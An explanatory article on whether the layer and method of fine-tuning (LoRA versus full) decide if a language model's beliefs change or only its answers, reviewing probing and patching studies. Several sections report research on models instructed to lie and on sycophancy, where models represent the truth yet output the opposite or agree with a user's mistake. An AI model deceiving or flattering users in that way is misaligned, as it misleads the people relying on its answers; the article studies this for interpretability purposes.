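# Does the location of fine-tuning updates decide whether a language model's beliefs change or only its outputs?

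## What it would mean to change a belief, and why location might matter

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. It can turn a text predictor into an assistant, add skills or insert facts. Suppose a model gives 350°F as the usual temperature for baking a cake, and after fine-tuning gives 450°F. Training may have changed what the model represents as true, so that it also uses 450°F when writing a recipe or the control program for an oven. Or the model may still represent 350°F as true, and training may have changed only how it answers when someone asks.

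A model's answer alone doesn't show whether training changed its belief or only its output. If some parts of the network store facts and others only phrase answers, the location of the weight changes should reveal which kind of change training made. Judging this idea requires some knowledge of how the network works.

### The machinery

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. There are 32 layers in some of the smaller models discussed below and 80 in the largest. Each layer contains an attention module and a feed-forward module. The attention module consists of many small units, called heads, that copy information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. The feed-forward module, often called an MLP, works on each position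 separately. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score for every possible next token.

Neither module replaces the vector it receives. Each computes something from it and adds the result back, so that after layer l the vector is

h(l) = h(l−1) + attention output + feed-forward output.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and points out that whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. A number added at layer 3 can therefore go unused until layer 30, which will be a problem for the shortcut.

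Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they are the same for every prompt. Activations, which include the residual stream, are the numbers the network computes from a particular prompt. Here, a representation is information that the activations carry, and the readout is the computation that turns a representation into an answer. Fine-tuning changes activations only by changing weights.

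Full fine-tuning lets every weight move. That is expensive for large models, and Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. It leaves each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and trains a small addition to it:

W = W₀ + sBA

If W₀ is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k. The rank r is small, and s is a scaling constant, usually written α/r. Hu and colleagues start B at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. A 4096 × 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 4096 × 8 + 8 × 4096 = 65,536, or 1/256 as many.

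LoRA's rank limits the form of the change to a matrix, but adapters can be placed on any matrix in any layer. Knowing that a model was trained with LoRA is therefore not enough to tell where its weights changed. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices and left the feed-forward modules frozen, whereas the experiments in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) used adapters on both.

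Researchers rely mostly on two tools to look inside a model. The first, a linear probe, is a simple classifier fitted on labelled examples. It uses a weighted sum of activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether a statement is true. A successful probe shows that the information is present in an easily extracted form, but not that the model uses it. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) gives a clear example. In six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions, probes separated German texts by human writers from AI-generated ones well, but the models' own answers to the same question did not, and often ranked the texts in the wrong order.

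Activation patching tests whether a particular activation affects a model's answer. The experimenter saves an activation from a run on one prompt and substitutes it for the corresponding activation during a run on another prompt. If the answer changes, something in that activation matters for the answer.

### What counts as a belief

The cake example comes from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether a model trained on a false claim has absorbed it or is only repeating it. The paper defines belief depth as how far an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary pretraining. Its criteria are generality (the model uses the claim in tasks that bear on it only indirectly), robustness (the model maintains the claim after further reasoning and direct challenge) and internal representation (the activations for the claim resemble those for statements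 the model already treats as true). A later section covers the tests.

Following these criteria, "belief" throughout means a claim that the model represents as true and uses beyond answering direct questions about it. The word does not imply consciousness. A "report" is what the model outputs when someone asks about the claim. Each criterion is a matter of degree, so a belief can be partly changed, and a model may meet the criterion for generality but not the one for robustness.

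### Where the layer hypothesis came from

The hypothesis under test is that early and middle layers store facts and late layers put the answer into words. If so, fine-tuning only the late layers should change what the model says but not what it believes, and changing a belief should require changing early or middle layers.

The best-known precursor of this idea does not mention layers. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that the training that makes it an assistant teaches it which formats to use with people. To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses. Human judges rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. The result shows that a small dataset can be enough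 to produce good responses, but it is indirect evidence about knowledge, because the judges compared whole responses and the study did not examine what had changed inside the model.

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) argue that the hypothesis gives "knowledge" and "capabilities" no precise meaning, and that its supporters rely on different observations: fine-tuning needs few examples, it needs to change few parameters, or a good prompt works without any training. They propose to measure the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that, for many difficult tasks, access to a pretrained model makes that program very short. In their experiments, 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some tasks. (At two bytes per number, the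 single rank-8 adapter counted above takes 131 kilobytes.) This makes the hypothesis measurable, but the number of kilobytes doesn't show where in the model they go or what they do there. Replacing one stored fact with another might also take very few kilobytes.

Others doubt the hypothesis even in its loose form. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) found that reasoning performance kept improving with more fine-tuning examples, and that suitable post-training made models much better at using new knowledge to answer multi-step questions. The paper calls the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

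Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) came closest to a test by location in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. They took base versions of Llama 2, kept every layer fixed, and trained only a correction to the final matrix, which turns the last vector into token scores. They trained the correction to imitate the token probabilities of the corresponding chat model. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual answers to misleading questions, the 7-billion-parameter base model gave true and informative answers 34% of the time, the corrected model 66%, and the chat model 68%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the figures were 23%, 55% and 71%. Scores in school mathematics rose less. The smaller base model scored 3.7%, the corrected model 14.0%, and the chat model 23.0%. Chen and colleagues report that, averaged over the two sizes, the correction recovered 78% of the chat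 model's gain in truthfulness and 58% of its gain in mathematics.

For any given text, the corrected model has exactly the same residual stream as the base model, because no layer changed. So a large part of what looks like greater truthfulness can come from changing the readout alone, though not all of it. In one example, the corrected model set out a bakery bill in the chat model's orderly steps but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694. Here, changing the last matrix reproduced the chat model's style but not its correct addition.

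*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) roughly divides a model's layers into four stages, based on experiments that delete single layers or swap adjacent ones. The first layers combine tokens into meaningful units. The next build up features from context, and there probe accuracy rises a lot while the next-token prediction improves little. Later layers build up support for particular predictions, and the last ones sharpen the result by removing features that are no longer useful. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), reviewing earlier work, reports that fine-tuning adjusts how confidently a model responds but leaves the places where facts are stored unchanged, and that the final layers drive instruction following.

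A more specific version circulated in online discussions of AI deception in 2023. In that version, the second half of the network works out the relevant facts, then slants them to suit the context, then chooses words. When a reader asked for evidence, the person who had described it could not find a source for the slanting step. The research people could point to was on models instructed to lie.

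### Models told to lie

Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, gave Llama-2-70b-chat simple true or false statements, with a system prompt that asked for either honest or false answers. They kept only statements that a smaller model of the same family judged correctly and confidently, so that wrong answers would not come from ignorance. With the prompts that best induced lying, the model answered correctly less than 5% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so to score that low the model must have had some estimate of the truth and systematically answered the opposite.

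Campbell and colleagues then fitted truth probes separately under the honest and lying instructions. Up to about layer 23 of 80, many probes for honest runs also worked on lying runs, and the two sets pointed in nearly the same direction. In later layers they pointed in opposite directions, and transfer accuracy fell as low as 10%. Consistent with this, patching attention activations from honest runs into lying runs at layers 19 to 23 raised the model's accuracy from 2% to 63%. Patching only 46 attention heads in those layers, 0.9% of all heads in the network, raised accuracy further, to 83% on scientific facts. Results varied by topic, and with the same lying prompt accuracy was only 40% on statements about inventors. Campbell and colleagues interpret these results to mean that the model first estimates whether the statement is true and then negates the estimate.

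A newer study, *Representations in Motion* (Yang, Chan and colleagues, 2026), finds the same pattern in a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers measured the direction that separates true from false statements, both when the model was honest and when it was lying. The two directions start out parallel, begin to diverge at around layer 9 of 32, and end up nearly opposite. This held across a wide range of the 156 lying prompts the researchers wrote. It also happened when the model had to say whether an object was to the left or right from another person's viewpoint, which involves no lying, so the reversal is not specific to dishonesty. It seems more like what a transformer does whenever it must transform something it has represented before answering. Patching a few middle-layer heads changed both the answer and the direction. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign of a common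 cause, but do not conclude that the reversal produces the lie.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) supports something close to the idea that a model first represents a fact and then reverses it in its output, at least for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistake. In twelve open-weight models, largely the same attention heads carried a signal that a statement was wrong, whether the model was judging an isolated claim or responding to a user who believed it. In the seven models also tested on instructed lying, the rankings of heads by importance correlated strongly with those for sycophancy (0.73 to 0.93). Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on factual judgments went from 69% to 70%. The parallel result for Qwen3-8B is weaker evidence because its accuracy stayed at 50%, which is chance on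 a true-or-false task.

Other work fits the sequence less well. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for false answers to questions such as the capital of Australia, and silenced modules one group at a time. The feed-forward modules in roughly layers 1 to 15 were crucial to lying when they acted on the formatting tokens between the question and the answer. The final position took in their output at around layer 13. Silencing 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads cut lying to the rate of ordinary mistakes. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that patching between plain and deceptive runs starts to affect the answer at about layer 12, well before the layers where the model retrieves the answer. An instruction to deceive can apparently shape the retrieval itself, in which case the model has no finished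 true answer to flip.

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, suggest that the factual signal survives a deceptive instruction and that later layers change which token the model outputs. They could predict the instructed answer from mid-depth activations under honest, neutral and deceptive prompts, but they acknowledge that their probes cannot prove this explanation causally. Under a deceptive prompt, the instructed answer is the opposite of the true one, so a probe trained only on deceptive prompts succeeds whether the activations carry the fact, the planned lie or both. The study also finds the largest differences between truthful and deceptive runs at around layers 10 to 15 of 32, which is earlier than this explanation would suggest.

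This research only partly supports the layer hypothesis. It shows that a network can carry a usable truth signal and still output the opposite. But the decisive layers are in the first half of the network, less than a third of the way up in Llama-2-70b-chat, rather than among the last few. The researchers also used a prompt to produce the lie, without changing any weights, and a fine-tuned model may not produce false answers in the same way.

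### A toy model

A network with only a few numbers in it shows what location can and cannot settle. Let x be the input, and let an early layer compute an internal state s = a·x (this s has nothing to do with the LoRA scale). The model then gives two answers:

first answer = b·s + g

second answer = 2·s

The first answer is the reply to the direct question, and the second is a consequence that depends on the same state. For example, the first could be the usual baking temperature for a cake, and the second the setting in an oven's control program. The number g is a separate entry in the residual stream that affects only the first answer. At the start, a = b = x = 1 and g = 0, so the first answer is 1 and the second is 2.

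| Change | Internal state s | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Early: a = −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Late: b = −1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Early: a layer writes g = −2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

Setting a = −1 changes the belief, because it reverses both the state s and its consequence. Setting b = −1 changes only the report. These two updates fit the layer hypothesis, but the one in the last row is a counterexample. It makes an early layer write −2 into the stream, where nothing uses the number until the readout adds it to the first answer. The state and its consequence stay the same, so judging by location alone would wrongly classify this update as a change of belief. Size would not distinguish the three updates either, since each changes a single number.

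Behaviour can also mislead. Suppose a late update sets b = −1 and replaces the 2 in the second answer with −2. The answers become −1 and −2, exactly as if the belief had changed, although s is still 1. Imitating a changed belief this way takes only two corrections here, but it would take a hundred for a belief with a hundred consequences, unless the answers share a late step that training can reverse once. A change that appears across many consequences is therefore good evidence of a changed belief, but the internal criterion is still needed. That criterion is harder to apply in a real network than in the toy model, because s and g lie in the same vector and a probe may pick up either.

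### Three meanings of location

Discussions of where fine-tuning acts tend to conflate three questions: where the weights are allowed to change, where they actually change, and where the effect appears in the activations. The experimenter settles the first before training starts. Chen and colleagues allowed changes in only one matrix, at the very end of the model, and Hu and colleagues include in their comparisons a version of GPT-2 in which only the last two layers could learn. Training determines the second. A run with adapters in every layer may produce most of its effect through a few of them, and a large change in a matrix may still have little effect on the answer in question. Probes and patching address the third, which is the only one the studies of prompted lying bear on.

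For a fixed text, changing a layer's weights cannot alter the activations in earlier layers, so if an activation differs at layer 5, some weight at or before layer 5 must have changed. But a difference that first matters to the answer at layer 25 may come from weights changed at any layer up to that one, as with the number g. Late updates can also affect early layers once the model starts generating text, because each new token becomes input and passes through every layer. A late update that changes the first word of an answer can therefore change all the activations for the tokens that follow.

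Laubrock's experiments on authorship are a real example of the last row of the table. On average, post-training had made the models' answers worse at telling human from AI text. For two models with published checkpoints from each stage of training, Laubrock ran the lower layers of one checkpoint into the upper layers of another and found that the weights responsible were in the early layers. From the middle of the network upwards, however, swapping activations between checkpoints transferred the change only at the positions after the text, where the question is, and not at the positions of the text. The early weights had changed how the models got from the text to an answer. The match with the toy model is close but not perfect, because in one of the two models the activations at the text also contributed below mid-depth.

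## LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

LoRA trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, but research comparing the two suggests that a low-rank update need not be a shallow one. The use of LoRA is therefore not a good reason to assume that training changed only what a model says and not what it believes. This research mostly measures skills, so its bearing on beliefs is indirect.

### Learning less and forgetting less

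In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics, using either up to 20 billion tokens of raw text or a smaller set of questions with answers. They measured the new skill and the average score on three tests of common sense and school science. Researchers in this area call a drop in the second score forgetting.

When trained on raw code, the fully fine-tuned model scored 26.3% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The best LoRA model, with rank 256, scored 22.4%, which full fine-tuning had roughly matched after a fifth of the data. But the LoRA model kept more of its other abilities, scoring 61.7% on the unrelated tests, compared with 54.5% for the fully fine-tuned model.

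When models were trained on questions and answers about code, the gap in learning between LoRA and full fine-tuning depended on the adapter's rank. A rank-16 adapter scored 35.8% after four passes through the data, while a rank-256 adapter reached 49.8% and full fine-tuning peaked at 49.7%. So some of LoRA's apparent shallowness came from using an adapter too small for the dataset. How much less LoRA forgot also varied. After training on raw mathematical text, the rank-256 model and the fully fine-tuned one scored almost the same on the unrelated tests (61.6% and 61.3%). *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that ordinary LoRA can still forget a lot.

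Biderman and colleagues also examined the weight changes from full fine-tuning on raw code. Accounting for 90% of such a change took 10 to 100 times as many independent directions as a typical LoRA adapter has. Adding faint random noise to a weight matrix produces a similar pattern, so this result is weak evidence that full fine-tuning changes the model more deeply. Biderman and colleagues acknowledge that reproducing a weight change may take more directions than doing the task does. Many of the extra directions may therefore do nothing useful.

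### Intruder dimensions

Two methods can reach the same score through different changes to the weights. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked for such differences with the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple operations:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term measures how much of the input lies along the direction v, multiplies that amount by the strength σ, and writes the result along the direction u. The u directions are perpendicular to one another, as are the v directions, and the terms run from strongest to weakest. The test then goes as follows:

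1. Decompose the same matrix before and after fine-tuning.
2. Take the ten strongest u directions of the tuned matrix.
3. Compare each one with every u direction of the original matrix, using the cosine of the angle between them (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones).
4. If even the best match falls below a chosen threshold, count the direction as an intruder dimension.

A single rank-one update can create an intruder. For example, a 4 × 4 matrix with 4, 3, 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has the four coordinate axes as its directions. Adding 2.5 to all sixteen entries is a rank-one change, and it makes the strongest direction about (0.58, 0.52, 0.47, 0.43), with strength 12.6. Those four numbers are also its cosines with the old directions. All four are below 0.6, so with that threshold the new direction counts as an intruder. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a new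 direction's cosines with the old ones can all be as low as 1/64.

In Llama-2-7B, LoRA produced intruders at ranks up to 256. Full fine-tuning almost never did, and neither did a rank-2048 adapter trained on mathematics. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the model's existing strong directions, whereas LoRA added new ones.

Shuttleworth and colleagues then weakened the strongest intruder in each matrix. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics with a rank-256 adapter, reducing these intruders to 30% of their strength cut forgetting by a third and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening original directions of similar strength made forgetting worse.

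With a high learning rate (the size of each training step), LoRA could forget more than full fine-tuning. LoRA also lost earlier skills faster than full fine-tuning when the researchers trained RoBERTa, a small older language model, on six tasks in a row.

### When the two methods match

Many earlier comparisons used small adapters or poorly chosen learning rates. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from an AI company that works on fine-tuning, reports tests of ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, with a separate search for the best learning rate in each case. LoRA's best rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. LoRA then learned as well as full fine-tuning under two conditions: the adapters had to cover all the layers, especially the feed-forward modules, and they had to have enough capacity for the information in the training data. (It still did worse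 in some runs with large batches.)

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its own attempts, needs little capacity. In Thinking Machines' experiments, rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning. Each attempt in their setup ends in one reward, which conveys roughly one bit, so ten thousand problems with 32 attempts each supply about 320,000 bits. Even a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has three million parameters.

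The same arithmetic applies to beliefs. For a language model, text carries about one bit of information per token, so a thousand-token document explaining that cakes bake at 450°F carries about a thousand bits, which even a tiny adapter can store. This capacity doesn't guarantee that the model will use the claim when it programs an oven, but it removes one reason to expect that LoRA can change only its answers to direct questions. Slocum and colleagues implanted fairly deep beliefs through LoRA, as a later section describes.

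Adapters on attention alone did much worse than adapters on the feed-forward modules alone, even though they had slightly more parameters (250 million versus 240 million). Adding attention adapters to the feed-forward ones did not improve results further. Biderman and colleagues likewise traced most of LoRA's improvement in programming to the feed-forward modules.

This could mean that feed-forward modules store knowledge. Thinking Machines instead suggests that these modules have the most influence on how a small amount of training changes the model's predictions because they contain most of its weights. The experiments do not show which explanation is right, but they do show that a LoRA run restricted to attention, like those in the original LoRA paper, is a poor test of what low-rank updates can do.

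### Where the weights change

When fine-tuning can change every layer, the later layers often change most. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* measured the change in attention matrices during ordinary fine-tuning on example answers. In OLMo2-13B, the change was about 0.05 in the early layers, rose after the midpoint and passed 0.10 in the last layer. The activations of published models showed a similar pattern. In OLMo2-32B, a similarity score between the base and tuned versions, where 1 means the same structure, stayed above 0.98 up to about layer 56 and fell to about 0.94 at the end.

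Bohnet, Dangovski and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Adaptation*, found much the same with LoRA. They trained the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to label parts of speech. The largest updates were in roughly layers 20 to 31, with a separate band near layer 13, while layers 0 to 8 hardly changed. This pattern was in place by step 800 and had barely changed by step 3,000. Like LoRA, full fine-tuning changed mostly the attention weights, but its changes were more than ten times larger.

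This only weakly supports the layer hypothesis, even though fine-tuning seems to leave the supposed fact-storing layers largely alone. Late layers may change most simply because they are closest to the output, since both papers suggest that the training signal weakens as it travels back towards the early layers. Labelling parts of speech also gives a model few new facts to store, so the experiment provides little evidence about where a new fact would be stored. And the early layers of OLMo2-13B did change, about half as much as the last layer, though the measurements don't show that half as much change has half the effect.

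Fine-tuning can also change which layers' activations matter most for a correct answer. In *L2-LoRA*, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) added noise to prompts, then restored the clean activation of one layer at a time and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned. In the base Llama-2-7B, restoring lower layers helped most. In versions trained for mathematics or code, the layers that helped most were higher. They concluded that task knowledge had moved to higher layers, but we can't tell from this shift which weights training changed.

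*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) compares a reinforcement learning run that used LoRA with one that used full fine-tuning. LoRA changed the weights about one-seventh as much, relative to their original size. No weight in either run moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the weights in its matrix. The one-seventh ratio is rough because the LoRA run trained a 32-billion-parameter model for 100 steps, while the full fine-tuning run trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps.

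LoRA also left two matrices unchanged: the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into the first vectors, and the output matrix at the other end of the model. This was because of where the adapters were placed, not because the updates were low-rank. Any new answer from Verma's LoRA model therefore had to come from changes to the layers in between. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, only the output matrix could change.

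Verma thinks LoRA protects a model's abilities by leaving the embedding and output matrices unchanged. With extended reasoning switched on, the 14-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics competition fell from 45.8% to 22.2% after full fine-tuning, while a LoRA version of the same size scored 46.7%. But full fine-tuning also changed all the other matrices and again ran for twice as many steps, so the comparison doesn't show that changes to the embedding and output matrices caused the drop.

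### Equal budgets, unequal effects

Sehanobish and Lovering (2026), in *Not How Many, But Which*, varied the position of the trainable weights while keeping their number fixed. They froze LoRA's A matrices and trained only some entries in the B matrices. One version picked these entries at random. The others picked the entries with the largest gradients (how much the loss changes with a small change in each weight), measured on a few dozen examples before training.

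In ordinary instruction fine-tuning, the position of the updates hardly mattered. Training 50,000 randomly chosen entries raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on a set of seven tests from 53.0% to 61.6%. The better of two gradient-based methods for choosing entries gave 62.1%, and training a full adapter gave 62.4%.

The results differed for reinforcement learning on school mathematics. Training 10,000 random entries barely raised the same model's score, from 9.5% to 9.8%, while training 10,000 well-chosen entries raised it to 64.2%, slightly above the full adapter's 62.8%. The gap between random and well-chosen entries was much smaller in Llama models that had already learned to follow instructions.

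The explanation is how updates add up. In ordinary fine-tuning, successive gradients point in similar directions (their average cosine was 0.76 for this model), so training almost any set of weights makes steady progress. In reinforcement learning the average was 0.04, so updates push most weights one way and then back, and only the few with a consistent gradient move far. The chosen entries moved 1.4 to 2.1 times as far as the random ones, but distance alone doesn't explain the result, because random sets with a similar total weight change still barely changed the model's predictions.

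Between 70% and 98% of the chosen entries were in layers 0 to 4, at the opposite end of the model from the large changes described above. The two findings are compatible because one concerns how far weights moved and the other how useful it was to move them. Although these weight changes were mostly in early layers, the resulting differences in predicted tokens were largest in the late layers. Sehanobish and Lovering measured these differences by applying the model's final readout to the activations of every layer, a method that can miss early changes the readout can't yet use.

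### Why size is a poor measure

Some simple algebra explains why the size of a weight change reveals so little. Suppose fine-tuning adds a rank-one change σuvᵀ to a matrix, where u and v have length 1. The usual measure of its size, the norm, is σ. For an input x, the change adds

σ(v·x)u

to the matrix's output. The effect therefore also depends on v·x, which is how strongly the input points along v, and on what later layers do with a signal along u. If v·x is zero for every prompt about cakes, even a huge σ leaves the cake answers alone. A small σ can reverse an answer if v·x is large and later layers amplify the signal.

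A large change to a model's weights can leave its output the same on every prompt. In Llama's feed-forward modules, one matrix (the up-projection) scales a set of intermediate values, and another (the down-projection) turns them into the module's output. Doubling every weight in the first and halving every weight in the second does not change the module's output. The weight change is large by any norm, but the model's beliefs and reports stay the same.

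The toy model's three updates all produced the same first answer, but only one changed the belief. So even a perfect measure of an update's effect on the output would not show whether a belief had changed.

Blackwell's blog study *The Internal–Output Decorrelation* gives a loose illustration with real models. He ran 12 LoRA fine-tunes of Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, using four kinds of text. For each run, he compared the change in features inside the feed-forward modules with the change in next-token probabilities. In the largest model, advertising copy produced by far the biggest internal change (340 on his scale) and the smallest output change (0.48). Instruction data did the reverse, with an internal change of 40 and an output change of 1.41.

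Blackwell reports a rank correlation of −0.80 between the two measures at 70 billion parameters. That figure comes from four data points, and one in six random orderings of four points would give a correlation at least that negative. Across all 12 runs the correlation is +0.71, which he attributes to larger models scoring higher on both measures. The individual contrasts are more informative than either coefficient. He did not measure weight norms or beliefs, so his evidence does not establish his remark that instruction data changed what the model does "without changing what it knows."

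### Task scores and beliefs

Forgetting scores can't distinguish a model that has lost facts from one that has only stopped expressing them, even when the tests ask for facts. When Bohnet and colleagues fully fine-tuned Gemma on 64 examples of part-of-speech labelling, its accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real questions typed into Google, fell to zero in a few training steps. But the model had also begun to label the words in the instructions for other tasks instead of following them. A model that labels the words in a geography question instead of answering it may still represent the right answer. A smaller drop in accuracy under LoRA is ambiguous in the same way.

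The comparisons above measure only task scores, forgetting and the weights themselves. They show that we can't infer a superficial change from the fact that an update is low-rank, but they don't show whether LoRA and full fine-tuning change beliefs to the same depth at equal accuracy on the direct question. A direct test would train the same false claim into two copies of one model, one with each method, until their answers to the direct question matched, and then compare their recipes, oven programs and activations.

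## Training only some layers

A more direct test of the layer hypothesis keeps the training data fixed and varies which layers are trained. If late layers only determine how answers are worded, a model trained only in those layers should perform the trained task but make little use of the new information on other tasks. The most detailed experiment of this kind uses invented preferences instead of facts.

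### Learning preferences from choices

The design comes from *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025). The researchers invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom chooses between two items of one kind. Macbeth, for example, chooses between condos. Each item has five attributes, and five random weights between −100 and 100 set how much each attribute counts for that character. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character without showing them the weights. They then asked the models, in a fresh conversation, how heavily they weighed each attribute.

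The weights the models stated correlated with the weights implied by their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Common sense about condos can't explain this, because the weights were random. On the same questions, the untuned models' correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01.

OpenAI does not publish the weights of these models, so Plunkett and colleagues could not look inside them. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with the open Qwen3 models, using rank-8 LoRA adapters on the attention and feed-forward matrices of every layer. Each character scores an item as

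score = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + p₃x₃ + p₄x₄ + p₅x₅

where the p's are the hidden weights and the x's are the attributes, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose a character gives noise a weight of −100 and capacity a weight of 50, and two washing machines are otherwise identical. A machine with noise 0.2 and capacity 0.4 gets −20 + 20 = 0 from these attributes. One with noise 0.6 and capacity 0.9 gets −60 + 45 = −15, so the character picks the first.

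After training, there are three sets of weights to compare: the target weights p, the weights p̂ that best explain the model's own choices, and the weights p̃ that the model states when asked. Atkinson and colleagues define two measures, which they average over characters:

decision performance = corr(p̂, p)

faithfulness = corr(p̂, p̃)

A correlation of 1 means the two sets of weights rise and fall together, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposed. Faithfulness is how closely the model's report matches its behaviour, so a model that learned weights different from the training target would still be faithful if it reported the weights it learned.

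In the cake example, the model was trained on the direct question and tested for effects elsewhere. Here the model is trained on the choices, and the direct question tests an untrained use of the same information. High faithfulness is therefore evidence of generality.

All five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, reached a decision performance of about 0.9. Only the largest showed signs of learning to report its new preferences, and the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models ended with negative faithfulness, so their reports tended to contradict their choices. In a better-tuned run of the 32-billion-parameter model, accurate reports arrived long after good choices:

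| Training step | Decision performance | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Nothing in the training data asked for the weights at any point.

### Where the preferences are stored

To find out what changed between the two checkpoints, Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapters layer by layer, once from the bottom of the network and once from the top, and tracked how closely the model's choices and reports still matched the target weights. In the 64-layer model, the removals affected the faithful checkpoint 5 to 6 layers earlier than the unfaithful one. Preference information had apparently moved to lower layers during training.

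Longer training might move the information and improve the reports for separate reasons. Freezing layers is a better test of whether moving the information improves the reports. With adapters in all 40 layers, Qwen3-14B chose well but reported badly. Atkinson and colleagues trained new versions with adapters in only the first 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 or 35 layers. The versions limited to the first 10, 15 or 20 layers gave markedly more faithful reports than those in which later layers could also learn. They still chose well, with a decision performance of at least 0.75.

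Faithful reports appeared only when training could not change the late layers. Making the early layers trainable was not enough, since they were also trainable in the original run.

Atkinson and colleagues tested whether the restricted versions did better simply because they had fewer trainable weights. They froze the first layers instead and trained the rest. Faithfulness was about zero with the first 20 or more layers frozen, and negative with the first 5, 10 or 15 frozen. Small adapters helped only when they were in the early layers.

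The researchers also compared the parts of the network behind choices and reports. They froze the two 32-billion-parameter checkpoints and trained a small extra adapter on each for one new character at a time, which gave 32 matched pairs. The model chose well with either adapter in a pair, but it reported faithfully only with the one built on the later checkpoint. The researchers then used attribution patching, a fast gradient-based approximation to activation patching, to score how much each part of an adapter contributed to choices and how much to reports.

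The cosine similarity between the two sets of scores averaged 0.34 in faithful models and 0.08 in unfaithful ones (the 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.16 to 0.36). Contributions to reports peaked at layer 38 in both groups of models, while contributions to choices peaked at layer 38 in faithful models and layer 49 in unfaithful ones.

Attribution scores are only estimates, so Atkinson and colleagues also ran a causal check. They kept the adapter matrices that mattered most for one task, switched off the rest and tested the other task. To recover the same share of the full effect, faithful adapters needed only one-twelfth to one-eighth as many matrices as unfaithful ones. The similarity scores of the two groups overlap, so they are too noisy to classify a single model. Within the step-1,000 checkpoint, similarity was only weakly related to which characters' preferences the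 model reported faithfully (r = 0.20).

### Why early storage could matter

Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the pretrained network already has mechanisms for putting represented information into words, and that these mechanisms can use new information only if it is stored early enough in the network. Preferences stored early enough can affect both the choice and the report, while those stored later can affect only the choice. The toy model's updates to a and b differ in the same way.

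"Early" here means early relative to the layers that read the information. Layer 38 is already past the middle of Qwen3-32B.

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B to predict the outputs of a function, such as f(x) = 3x + 2, hidden behind a meaningless codename. They then asked it to describe the function in words or code. The model could do this when trained with an adapter on one early or middle layer (layer 2 was best for 3x + 2), but its accuracy was low when the adapter was on a late layer. With adapters on all layers at once, it failed almost completely.

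In many of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the adapter did little more than add a nearly constant vector to the activations. They therefore propose that training steers activations towards a representation of the concept that the base model already has and that other parts of the network already use. If so, the codename gains many uses at once because training connects it to a representation that already has those uses.

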